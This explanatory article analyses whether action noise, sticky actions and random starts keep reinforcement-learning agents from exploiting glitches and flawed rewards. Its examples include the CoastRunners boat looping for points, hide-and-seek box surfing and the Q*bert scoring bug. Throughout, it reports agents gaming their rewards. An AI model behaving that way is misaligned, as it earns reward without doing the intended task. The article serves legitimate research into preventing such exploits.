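# Whether environment randomization and action noise stop agents from exploiting glitches

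## Exploits and the case for adding randomness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Such programs often find exploits, which are ways of earning reward that the designers did not intend, through a flaw in the environment or in the reward. For example, a boat in a racing game circles to collect points and never finishes the race, or a player in a simulated game of hide-and-seek surfs on top of a box to reach its opponents' shelter. One common remedy is to make the environment less repeatable. Engineers add noise to the program's actions or observations, vary its starting position, or change the physics from run to run, hoping that exploits that depend on precision will stop working. Researchers have tried this mostly in Atari games and robotics. It is still unclear whether this stops programs from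 exploiting flaws or only leaves the exploits that tolerate randomness.

### How an agent learns

Researchers call the learner the *agent* and whatever it interacts with the *environment*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a loop in which the agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state before choosing again. An observation can contain less information than the environment's full condition, which the field calls the *state*. For example, a single frame of an Atari game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Each step also produces a reward, a single number that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as an indication of how well the agent is performing. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end point, which in a video game is often the loss of the last life.

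The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In the usual notation, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment then moves to state s′. Training is a search for a policy with a high expected return:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the randomness in both the policy and the environment. Adding noise to the environment usually means changing p, which can change how much reward a policy gets even if the reward function stays the same.

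Most of this learning happens in software, since a real robot learns slowly and can break. A *simulator* is a program that imitates part of the world, such as a robot's legs and the floor under them, and always simplifies it. An *emulator* reproduces a particular machine closely enough to run that machine's original software. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard platform for research on Atari games, contains an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that almost all the platform's games are deterministic, meaning that the same actions from the same start always lead to the same outcome.

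In a deterministic environment, an agent can do well without observing anything. An *open-loop* policy replays a fixed list of actions regardless of what happens, while a *closed-loop* policy reacts to what the agent observes. Crossing a dark bedroom by counting steps is an open-loop policy, and it can fail if someone moves a chair. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm that uses both. Its first phase explores a deterministic game and stores the list of inputs that led to each situation it reaches. Only the second phase trains a neural network that can respond to the screen.

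### Two sources of exploits

The reward an agent maximizes is seldom what its designers care about. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls the reward the agent maximizes the proxy reward and what the designers care about the true reward. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A pair of reward functions is "hackable" if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the expected return on one and lowers it on the other.

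Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Training on the proxy would therefore favor the worse robot.

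Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem covers both noisy and deterministic environments, so noise cannot make an imperfect proxy safe in this strict sense. Noise can still change how much the exploiting policies earn and how likely training is to produce them, so the case for randomness has to rest on those two effects.

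*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems doing things their developers had not expected, and sorts reward hacking by where the flaw lies. Sometimes the reward signal is flawed, so the agent follows the scoring rules but misses the point of the task. In other cases the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has a glitch or lacks a constraint, which the agent uses to get around the challenge. Developers usually fix the first kind of flaw by rewriting the reward and the second by patching the environment.

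The boat-racing game CoastRunners is the best-known case of a flawed reward. Most human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players.

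(Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners as an Atari game. OpenAI's own account has the agent training through Universe, a different platform, so the boat should not count as evidence about the Atari benchmark.)

DeepMind (2020) interprets the case as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it does not have to find the final goal by chance. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, potential-based shaping assigns a value to each position and rewards the agent for the change in value as it moves. A boat that returned to where it started would gain nothing under this scheme, whereas reappearing targets reward it on every lap.

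The hide-and-seek agents show the other kind of flaw. Two teams played in a simulated arena, and the designers rewarded each for what they wanted it to do, hiding or finding. In early versions the arena had no edge, so the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backward with it forever, out of sight, and the seekers could never win. After the researchers closed off the arena, the agents found errors in the simulated physics that allowed other exploits, such as box surfing.

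Dharna and colleagues call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment together define the task. They often have to classify a case by how it was fixed. To stop the runaway hiders, for example, the researchers added walls, which changed the environment, and a penalty for leaving the play area, which changed the reward. In an experiment on the strategy game StarCraft II, the agents learned that if they ran out of the zone in which they had control, the game's built-in AI took over and fought well on their behalf. The researchers altered the zone's boundary to prevent this. Had they penalized the agents instead, Dharna and colleagues would have classified the same behavior under flawed rewards. The CoastRunners exploit also depended partly on the environment. Without the lagoon, or with the targets placed a little differently, the boat would probably not have learned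 to go in circles.

Adding randomness changes the environment but not the reward function. That makes it a natural fix to try for a glitch, but it is less clear why it should help when the score itself rewards the wrong behavior.

### Whose randomness, and when

Learning agents already act randomly some of the time, because to discover anything new they must try actions other than the one that currently looks best. The simplest method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimated value. An environment can do much the same by sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one, and Machado and colleagues note that the two methods have the same form. But engineers can turn off exploration when training ends, while noise in the environment affects every policy for as long as it is present.

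The two can also teach different lessons. Many algorithms learn a table or a network of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, set out two standard ways to update it. Q-learning moves the estimate toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent in the next state. Sarsa, the other method, drops the maximum and uses the value of the action that the agent really takes next, random slips included.

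In a textbook grid world, the shortest path to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With ε at 0.1, Q-learning learns the values of the path along the edge, and its agent occasionally falls off while exploring. Sarsa learns a longer path away from the edge. If the environment causes the slips instead, they affect the reward r and the next state s′, which both algorithms use, so both account for the risk of walking near the edge. Similarly, when an exploit depends on exact moves, a Q-learning agent's own exploration noise may interrupt the exploit without lowering the value the agent assigns to it.

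An agent's random actions can still keep it from getting back to something promising it has found, which Ecoffet and colleagues call "derailment." Derailment is more likely when the route is longer and more precise. It can keep an agent from settling into an exploit or from reaching the intended solution. Montezuma's Revenge, one of the hardest Atari games for these methods, requires precise sequences of hundreds of actions between rewards.

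*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between adding noise during training, to prevent a bad policy from forming, and adding it only at test time, to detect one that has already formed. Noise added only at test time doesn't change the agent's incentives during training. An exploit still earns its full reward throughout training, and the developers find out about it afterward, if the score drops.

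Zhang and colleagues tested randomness both as a training aid and as a detector, using agents that had to collect good objects in mazes and avoid bad ones. In training, they started the agent from random places or had the environment repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. Scores on unfamiliar mazes improved a little, but the agents could still memorize mazes whose rewards the researchers had scrambled at random. The noise did worse as a detector, because agents that failed on new mazes still scored well on the old ones when the researchers added the same disturbances. Memorizing a maze is not quite an exploit in the sense used here, so this result does not settle whether noise can detect or prevent exploits, but it gives reason not to treat a steady score under noise as proof of good behavior.

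Training with noise can also make agents perform worse. Bono and colleagues rebuilt PacMan, Pong and Breakout and added random error to the table of transition probabilities, so that the game sometimes jumped to a position the normal rules forbid. They trained some agents in the noisy game and others in the clean one, then tested both groups in the noisy game. In several cases the agents trained in the clean game did better, including on one of the PacMan layouts at both low and high noise. This advantage depended on exploration, and the clean-trained agents did worse where they had failed to visit the same situations as the noise-trained ones.

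Ecoffet and colleagues see no principled reason to forbid training in a deterministic simulator if developers only need a reliable policy at the end. In their own deterministic training, however, the highest-scoring sequence exploited a bug in 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The bug let the agent stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. The team removed those sequences by hand before the noisy second phase began.

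### The argument in three premises

People who add randomness to stop exploits seldom spell out their reasoning. It comes to something like this:

1. Exploits need exact, repeatable conditions.
2. Randomness breaks those conditions and so lowers what exploits pay.
3. Once the exploits pay less, the best policy left is the intended one.

The sections that follow test these premises against experiments. All three have some initial plausibility.

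Some glitches clearly need precision. The hide-and-seek agents learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it through a wall, which worked only if they drove it into the corner at just the right angle. Machado and colleagues mention bugs in the Atari game Q\*bert that an agent can trigger with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, though they cite a personal communication and give no figures. It is less clear whether the CoastRunners boat's exploit needed precision. Its loop depended on timing, but the boat kept earning points while it burned and crashed, and OpenAI did not report a trial with disturbed controls.

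The second premise is mostly arithmetic, because J(π) is an average. Suppose a glitch scores 1,000 points and honest play scores 300. If noise makes the glitch work only one time in ten, and a failed attempt scores nothing, the glitch averages 100 points. Even if noise also lowers the score for honest play by a tenth, honest play still averages 270. The argument depends on noise reducing the exploit's score more than it reduces the score for honest play.

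Games made for people generally remain solvable with some action noise, because designers have to allow for imprecise players. Ecoffet and colleagues make this point about an environment that sometimes repeats the last action, which they compare to a player holding a button slightly too long. *First return, then explore* (2020) adds that scores competitive with humans should also remain within reach.

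That shows that intended play survives the noise. The third premise is stronger, since intended play must also outscore every other strategy that survives. In CoastRunners, the loop earns 1.2 times the average human score. Even if noise did not affect the race score, it would have to reduce the loop's score by more than a sixth before racing for an average human score became the better choice. If noise reduced both scores by the same proportion, the boat would keep circling. There may also be strategies between the tight loop and the finished race, such as a looser circle, that earn slightly less than the loop and need less precise timing. *Displacement* occurs when randomness makes one exploit unprofitable and the agent switches to another, so the boat still does not finish the race.

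## How much noise an exploit can survive

A *brittle exploit* works only under exact timing, inputs or starting conditions, so small disturbances usually break it. A *robust exploit* still earns reward when something disturbs the agent's actions, inputs or starting position. Most exploits lie in between. The ramp trick in hide-and-seek is near the brittle end. An exploit in NetHack, a game that generates its dungeons at random, is near the robust end. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of heading for the amulet at the bottom. This strategy hardly depends on an exact sequence of moves.

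An exploit can also tolerate one disturbance but not another. For example, a trick that needs a button press on one exact frame may work from any starting position.

For a given kind of noise with strength ς, let p(ς) be the highest rate at which any policy could carry out the exploit. The exploit is robust to the noise if p(ς) stays close to p(0), the rate without noise, and brittle if p(ς) falls close to zero. There is no natural cutoff between robust and brittle, so the rate is more informative than the label.

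A policy can be more brittle than the exploit it performs. Open-loop solutions, which Machado and colleagues call brittle, tend to break under noise even when the task is forgiving. In the noisy second phase of Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues turned such solutions to Montezuma's Revenge into policies that could handle noise. Training began near the end of a successful run, and the starting point moved back toward the beginning as the agent learned to match the original score. This worked in 40 percent of attempts when the agent learned from one run, and in all five attempts when it learned from ten. The policies trained on ten runs finished the first level in 99.8 percent of noisy tests.

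The team had already removed the runs that used the treasure room bug, so the experiment does not show whether the bug would have survived the noise. But the retraining optimized only the score, so it could have found a reliable way to trigger the bug under noise, if one exists.

### A model of timing

The following illustrative model does not describe any particular game. It uses sticky actions, which means that at each frame, with probability ς (the stickiness), the environment repeats the last action it carried out instead of the one the agent has just chosen. Atari benchmarks usually set ς to 0.25. A repeat does no harm while the agent wants to keep doing the same thing, so the relevant quantity is k, the number of times the exploit requires a change of action.

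Suppose that each change must register on one exact frame and that a single miss ruins the attempt. Each change registers on time with probability 1 − ς, so the whole attempt succeeds with probability

(1 − ς)^k

With ς at 0.25, that is about 5.6 percent for 10 changes and 0.3 percent for 20.

Many tricks are probably less strict. Suppose instead that each change may register on any of w consecutive frames. The agent keeps sending the new action until it goes through, so it misses only if the environment repeats the old action w times in a row, which has probability ς^w. The attempt then succeeds with probability

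(1 − ς^w)^k

With 20 changes and a window of four frames, the success rate is about 92 percent. Four frames last a fifteenth of a second at the Atari's original speed of 60 frames per second. The table gives the model's success rates for other cases, with ς at 0.25.

| Frames allowed for each change | 10 changes | 20 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 0.3% | almost 0% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 0.2% |
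| 3 | 85% | 73% | 21% |
| 4 | 96% | 92% | 68% |

A little slack in timing makes a large difference because sticky actions seldom delay a change of action for long. The change arrives exactly j frames late with probability ς^j(1 − ς), which gives an average delay of a third of a frame at the usual setting. (Machado and colleagues print this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped, but the version here follows from their rule.) Many Atari agents also choose an action only every fourth frame and hold it in between. If the environment applies stickiness at every frame, the chance that a chosen action never takes effect during its four frames is only about 0.4 percent.

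The formula can underestimate or overestimate how much noise an exploit can survive. An agent that watches the screen may notice a miss and recover, which would make the exploit more robust than the formula implies. But small delays can add up and push later moves outside their timing windows.

### When an unreliable exploit still pays

A low success rate does not by itself make an exploit unprofitable. Let G be the average score when the exploit succeeds, F the average score when it fails and H the average score for intended play, all under the same noise. An agent that tries the exploit averages pG + (1 − p)F. If G is greater than F, this beats intended play when

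p > (H − F)/(G − F)

For the 1,000-point glitch in the previous section, the threshold is 270/1,000, or 27 percent, well above its 10 percent success rate under noise.

Now suppose that success scores 1,000,000 points, failure 5,000 and intended play 10,000. The threshold is 5,000/995,000, or about 0.5 percent, so the exploit can fail 99 times out of 100 and still score more on average than intended play. An exploit with 10 frame-perfect changes would average about 61,000 points at the usual stickiness, six times as much as intended play. It would still average more than intended play with up to 18 such changes, but with 20 its average would fall to about 8,200.

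Engineers could add more noise, but they would have to raise ς above about 0.41 to make the 10-change exploit unprofitable. An exploit with 20 changes and a four-frame window would require about 0.69, and new actions would then take effect more than two frames late on average. Intended play would probably suffer too, which would lower H and therefore the success rate that the exploit needs.

A larger penalty for failure can be more effective. If a failed attempt left the agent with −100,000 points instead of 5,000, the threshold would rise to 10 percent, and the exploit with 10 frame-perfect changes would not be worth attempting at the usual stickiness. A robot that might break itself while attempting a trick is in a similar position. In many video games, though, the penalty for a failed attempt is small. If there is no penalty, F equals H and the threshold is zero, so any chance of success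 makes the attempt worthwhile.

A rare bug in Montezuma's Revenge shows how a few successful exploits can raise an agent's average score. Garmulewicz, Michalewski and Miłoś (2018), in *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezuma's Revenge*, trained agents with the help of recorded expert play. One of their policies averaged 27,052 points over 100 test games, excluding games in which a previously unreported bug inflated the score. In the excluded games, agents occasionally scored more than 100,000 points, and once 804,900. The paper does not report how often this happened, but a single 804,900-point game would raise the average over 100 games by about 7,800 points, or 29 percent.

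### Free retries

The threshold above applies to an agent that gets one attempt. If it can make n independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 5.6 percent per attempt, fifty attempts give about a 94 percent chance of at least one success. For the exploit with 20 frame-perfect changes, fifty attempts give about a 15 percent chance, and the first success takes about 315 attempts on average.

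These retries do little harm only if the agent can try again after a failure without losing points or much time. Extra lives in video games often allow this. A player who dies in Montezuma's Revenge reappears where they entered the room. *First return, then explore* reports that one version of the agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly, because losing a life carried no penalty. Dying can even be a shortcut in Pitfall. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that a player who enters a room from the right and soon dies reappears on the left, beyond any hazards in the middle.

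Researchers can remove these retries by ending the episode at the first death, as *First return, then explore* did for that version of its agent. But Machado and colleagues recommend ending an episode only when the game is over, partly so that agents rely on as little game-specific information as possible. The agent can then use its spare lives for further attempts.

Search algorithms can also create their own retries. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) ran many copies of a game at once. When a copy died, they restarted it from a saved state of the most promising survivor. Even with sticky actions at ς = 0.25, they had to block a newly discovered bug in Montezuma's Revenge by hand. Only one copy has to pull off an exploit, because the others can continue from the state it reached.

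### Two exploits in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes the color of each cube it lands on. To finish a level, it must change them all while avoiding enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained agents on Q\*bert and seven other Atari games using an evolution strategy. This method makes many slightly altered copies of a policy, plays the game with each one, and combines the best scorers into the next policy. Each episode began with a random number of idle steps, up to 30. The paper mentions no sticky actions.

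The method found two exploits. In one, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed it over the edge. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new life, so it could keep repeating the cycle.

The other exploit used a bug. The agent finished the first level and then hopped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The cubes began to blink, but the game did not move on to the second level, and the agent quickly gained points, reaching nearly a million before the episode's time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said that it "certainly doesn't look right", according to BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*. He doubted that the arcade version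 would do the same, so the flaw may exist only in the Atari console version.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three Q\*bert policies with this method and tested each in 30 games with random idle starts. The policy that had found the bug failed to exploit it in 22 of those games. It still averaged 263,242 points, while the next best policy averaged 16,673 and the third 5,137. Its average is consistent with eight scores just under a million and 22 of a few thousand.

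These figures allow a rough check of the payoff rule. Even if the failed games had scored nothing, the bug would have needed to work in only about 1.7 percent of games to beat the next best policy, and it worked in 27 percent. Thirty games is a small sample, but the 95 percent confidence interval, about 12 to 46 percent, is still well above the threshold. The next best policy may not have been playing honestly either, because the paper does not identify which run produced the enemy-baiting cycle.

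The bug probably scored so highly because it needed precision only at the start. Once the cubes were blinking, the agent could apparently keep scoring without precise moves. The treasure room bug in Montezuma's Revenge is similar, since a specific sequence of actions is enough to trigger it. In the model, k counts only the moves needed to trigger the bug, while G grows for as long as the episode lasts. A shorter time limit would therefore have made the Q\*bert bug less attractive. With a limit a tenth as long and the other scores unchanged, the threshold would have been about 17 percent, which the bug would still have cleared.

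Enemy baiting works differently, because the agent has to succeed again in every cycle. Suppose the agent loses a life each time it fails, and the third failure ends the run. If each attempt works 90 percent of the time, the agent completes 27 cycles on average before the third failure. At 75 percent, it completes nine. Noise would reduce the reward gradually, because one missed move wouldn't end the loop. These success rates are hypothetical, since Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't report how reliable the baiting was.

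Their test of the bug also leaves out action noise. Random idle steps change how an episode begins, but they don't interfere with the agent's moves afterward. Sticky actions might have made the exploit fail more often. Under the model, with ς at 0.25 and the other scores unchanged, the exploit could have required up to 14 frame-perfect action changes and still beaten the next best policy. The paper does not report how many it required.

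### What the training method counts

The payoff rule compares averages, but some training methods select for high scores in single episodes. In each round, Chrabaszcz and colleagues made 798 altered copies of the current policy, played one episode with each and kept the top 50. Suppose every copy had a 0.5 percent chance of triggering a huge bonus. About four copies would get it in each round and take the top four places. Because the paper gives higher ranks more weight, those four would contribute about 26 percent of the update to the policy. Testing many copies gives the method many chances to trigger an exploit in each round, so it can move toward one that hardly ever works.

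Ranking also has the opposite effect, because it ignores the size of a win. A score of a million counts no more than a score of 20,000 if each is the best in its round. An evolution strategy can therefore learn an unreliable exploit because it sometimes gets the highest score, even when its average score is low.

Reward clipping and discounting also shrink large payoffs. Some Atari agents record only whether a reward is positive, negative or zero, so a gem worth 1,000 points counts the same as a coin worth 10. A million points spread evenly over the 25,000 steps that Chrabaszcz and colleagues allowed is 40 points per step, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would value that whole stream at only about 4,000 points when it began. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used neither method, so their agents may have had a stronger incentive to exploit the Q\*bert bug than many others would.

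Noise can also disrupt good play. The team's best Breakout policy made a hole in one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, a legitimate strategy that other learning methods also find. From some starting conditions, though, it lost quickly with only a few points. It averaged about 106 points across the 30 test games, with a spread of 158.

In Q\*bert, the bug worked from eight of the 30 starts, so the first premise of the case for randomness, that an exploit needs exactly repeatable conditions, was too strong. The second premise was partly right. If the bug would have worked every time from a fixed start, random starts cut its average payoff by nearly three-quarters, but the policy still scored almost 16 times as much as the next best one. Noise suppresses an exploit only when the exploit fails often enough to offset its payoff, and the Q\*bert bug would have had to fail in more than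 98 percent of games.

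## Sticky actions and random starts in Atari

Researchers first added noise to Atari games to stop programs from scoring well with open-loop policies, which replay a memorized list of moves. Such replay is an exploit, since it works only because the game repeats exactly. It is also very brittle, so it should be the easiest kind of exploit for noise to remove.

### Why Atari games repeat exactly

The Atari 2600 console had no source of true randomness. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes how programmers worked around this. Some games used a formula to produce a random-looking sequence of numbers, though the first number had to be fixed in the cartridge. The game advanced the sequence once per frame, even during the title screen. Because human players take an unpredictable time to press start, each playthrough began at a different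 point in the sequence. Other games drew their randomness from the player's moves.

A program playing through an emulator can start on the same frame every time. If it then makes the same moves, enemies that seem to move randomly repeat their moves too. Machado and colleagues note that the console's 128 bytes of memory and the joystick input determine the next state of the game.

Some of the same researchers built a program called the Brute to take advantage of this. Most Atari agents judge their situation from the last few frames on the screen. The Brute uses its entire history of actions (a) and observations (o) since the game began:

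hₜ = a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, oₜ

The Brute stores these histories in a tree, with a new branch for each action it tries. In a deterministic game, it needs only one visit to a branch to learn exactly what an action earns. It works backward from the ends of the branches to find the sequence of actions with the highest total, then replays that sequence in the next game. It occasionally tries a random action to look for a higher total.

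According to Machado and colleagues, an earlier study found that the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In their own comparison, which used a different procedure, the Brute beat two learning agents in Asterix and Space Invaders but lost to both in Beam Rider, Freeway and Seaquest.

### Testing noise on a memorizing agent

Hausknecht and Stone compared two agents, both produced by an evolutionary method, on 61 games. One had evolved in deterministic games and relied on memorized sequences. The other had evolved while making random moves 0.5 percent of the time. It scored lower but tolerated noise better. The ideal kind of noise would lower the first agent's scores without affecting the second's.

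Hausknecht and Stone first tried random starts, with 0 to 499 idle steps before play. This changed the memorizing agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But random starts also lowered the noise-trained agent's scores considerably, and the researchers thought the method might be too harsh.

Next, they replaced some of the agents' actions with random ones. Even replacing actions on 0.5 percent of frames drastically reduced the memorizing agent's scores. At 60 frames per second, that is about one random action every 3.3 seconds, so an agent can almost never play a memorized list of actions for a full minute without interruption. After one random action, the rest of the list may no longer fit the game.

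Randomly repeating the previous action came closest to the ideal. It hurt the memorizing agent as much as random actions did and had very little effect on the other agent. The paper shows only standardized scores pooled across all 61 games, so it is unclear how much scores changed in any particular game.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed random repeats, or sticky actions, as the standard form of noise for Atari. If aₜ is the action the agent chooses at frame t, and Aₜ is the action the emulator carries out, then

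Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

They wanted the executed action to depend only on the agent's choice and the last action executed. They also wanted to avoid changing the emulator or making the games harder for agents that do not rely on determinism.

To test the method, they trained three agents on five games, with and without sticky actions at ς = 0.25. The agents were the Brute; DQN (Deep Q-Network), a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates values from screen images; and Sarsa combined with a hand-designed description of the screen. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, and the table shows average scores over the last 100 episodes of training.

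| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, no noise | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

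The Brute lost between 62 and 96 percent of its score in four of the games and all of its small score in Freeway. DQN's score fell 11 percent in Asterix and changed by no more than 3 percent in the other games. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. But Sarsa lost 10 to 19 percent in every game except Freeway, so sticky actions may make some games a little harder even for agents that react to the screen.

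The Brute trained with the noise and estimated the probability of each outcome, but it still did badly because it treated every distinct history as a new situation. In the timing model above, 20 changes of action all register on time in only 0.3 percent of attempts at this stickiness, so the Brute rarely encounters a long history twice and learns little about what usually follows it. DQN doesn't need an exact repeat because it can respond to a similar-looking screen.

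### Other ways to add noise

Machado and colleagues compared sticky actions with several alternatives, each of which leaves something for an agent to exploit or creates a new difficulty.

| Method | What varies | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random no-ops | The number of idle steps before play | The game is deterministic afterward, and Freeway is unaffected |
| Human starts | The point in a recorded human game where the agent takes over | The game is deterministic afterward, and the choice of starting points can bias scores |
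| Random actions | Which action the emulator carries out | A single wrong move can be fatal |
| Random frame skips | How long each action lasts | The agent cannot react until the action ends |
| Communication delays | When an action reaches the game | Results depend on the hardware, and a fast connection removes the noise |

The first two methods change only the start of the game. With up to 30 no-ops there are just 31 possible starts, so a program could in principle memorize a separate list of actions for each. Machado and colleagues say that methods like the Brute still perform well under both. An agent keeps full control after the start, so it can still use a bug that needs perfect timing. The Q\*bert bug described earlier still worked in some games with random idle starts.

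Human starts also make scores harder to compare. A full game of Pong is worth up to 21 points, but an agent that takes over late in a game cannot earn that many.

Q\*bert also shows why the details of action noise matter, because one wrong hop can send the player off the pyramid. With random actions, that hop may be selected at random. With a random delay, an old move may continue after the agent has tried to stop. With sticky actions, the agent can switch to doing nothing before it reaches the edge, and the old move will probably have stopped by the time it lands. Sticky actions therefore disrupt intended play less than the other two methods, but they also cause less disruption to exploits that leave some room for error.

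Random frame skips vary how long an action lasts but not when it begins. An agent therefore has perfect reaction time at the start of each action, which could matter for a glitch that depends on pressing a button at the right moment.

### The dispute over Go-Explore

Go-Explore first explores a deterministic game, then trains a network under noise. It led researchers to argue about when the noise should begin. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reported an average score of over 400,000 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous best was 11,347. The only noise in training and testing was a random number of no-ops (actions that do nothing), up to 30.

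Irpan criticized the announcement in a blog post the same day. He objected that the comparison was unfair because the previous best method had faced sticky actions and Go-Explore had not. He thought retraining the networks with sticky actions would easily fix this. He was more concerned that Go-Explore's first phase needed a game that was deterministic or could be reset to any earlier state.

Lehman and colleagues replied a week later that they had followed the usual convention and had not known that the field was moving to sticky actions. They tested their existing networks with sticky actions, and later that month reported results for networks retrained with sticky actions. In the table, "game information" means that the exploration phase also used facts such as the player's position and room number.

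| Game and version | Tested with no-ops | Same networks, sticky actions | Retrained with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, screen only | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, game information | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall, game information | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

The networks lost 45 to 85 percent of their scores when they were first tested with sticky actions, so handling random starts had not prepared them for noise during play. Retraining recovered nearly all of the loss in two cases and about half in the third. Similarly, an exploit that fails when developers add noise in a test may fail only because the agent has not learned to perform it under noise, and further training could make it reliable.

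Irpan's concern about training is harder to settle. He imagines an archery game with two targets, one with a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and the other with a wider bullseye worth 50. Without wind, the tiny bullseye is the better choice, so a program that trains without wind will learn to aim for it. In strong, unpredictable wind, it is the better choice only if the archer can hit it more than half as often as the wide one. The second phase may then have to reproduce a shot that the wind makes impossible.

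Go-Explore's second phase could run into this problem, because Ecoffet and colleagues moved the starting point back only after the agent had matched the original run's score. An agent that sensibly switched to the 50-point target would keep falling short of the required 100 points, so its starting point would not move back.

In practice, this does not seem to have been a major obstacle in most of the Atari games tested. *First return, then explore* reports scores for 11 difficult games, with sticky actions in the second phase. The final policies outscored the average deterministic run in seven games, matched it in one and did worse in three. The largest relative drop was in Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588. The comparison somewhat favors the noisy phase, because each policy learned from ten runs and could follow the best one.

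The same paper includes a version of Go-Explore that can train with noise throughout. It learns a policy for returning to promising places instead of restoring a saved game. When both versions used game information, this one averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, while the two-phase version averaged 1,731,645 and 102,571. Noise explains at most part of this gap, because the two versions also explore differently and the noise-trained version was still improving when training ended.

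The Go-Explore paper proposed separate benchmarks, one with noise only in testing and one with noise in training as well. This separation seems reasonable if developers only want a reliable policy. The case for noise from the beginning is stronger if they want to prevent exploits, because a deterministic first phase gives agents full reward for brittle exploits.

### How Atari benchmarks changed

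Sticky actions began to appear as a default setting in 2018. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) released research software that turned them on for DQN and three of its successors, C51, Rainbow and IQN. The published versions of all four agents had not used them.

In Seaquest, C51 led by a wide margin under the published settings, but IQN led under Dopamine's. The agents' order in Space Invaders seemed to stay the same. Castro and colleagues attribute the change in the size of the scores mostly to sticky actions, but they also changed how much the agents explored and when an episode ended. The comparison therefore cannot show whether C51 had relied on determinism in Seaquest.

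Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, proposed a stricter set of rules called SABER. It uses sticky actions at ς = 0.25 in both training and testing, which they consider closer to realistic tasks. Agents must choose from all 18 joystick actions, even if some do nothing in a particular game, and get no signal when they lose a life. SABER also removes the usual time limit on episodes, so an agent that finds a reward loop can collect points from it for longer.

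When Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow under Machado and colleagues' recommendations, its median score fell from 4.20 to 2.61 percent of the human world record, on a scale where random play counts as zero. The mean fell from 24.10 to 17.09 percent. The drop can't be attributed to sticky actions alone, because the retest also hid the loss of lives from the agent and added the unused joystick actions. In addition, the original results came from the best policy found during training, while the retest averaged scores from training episodes.

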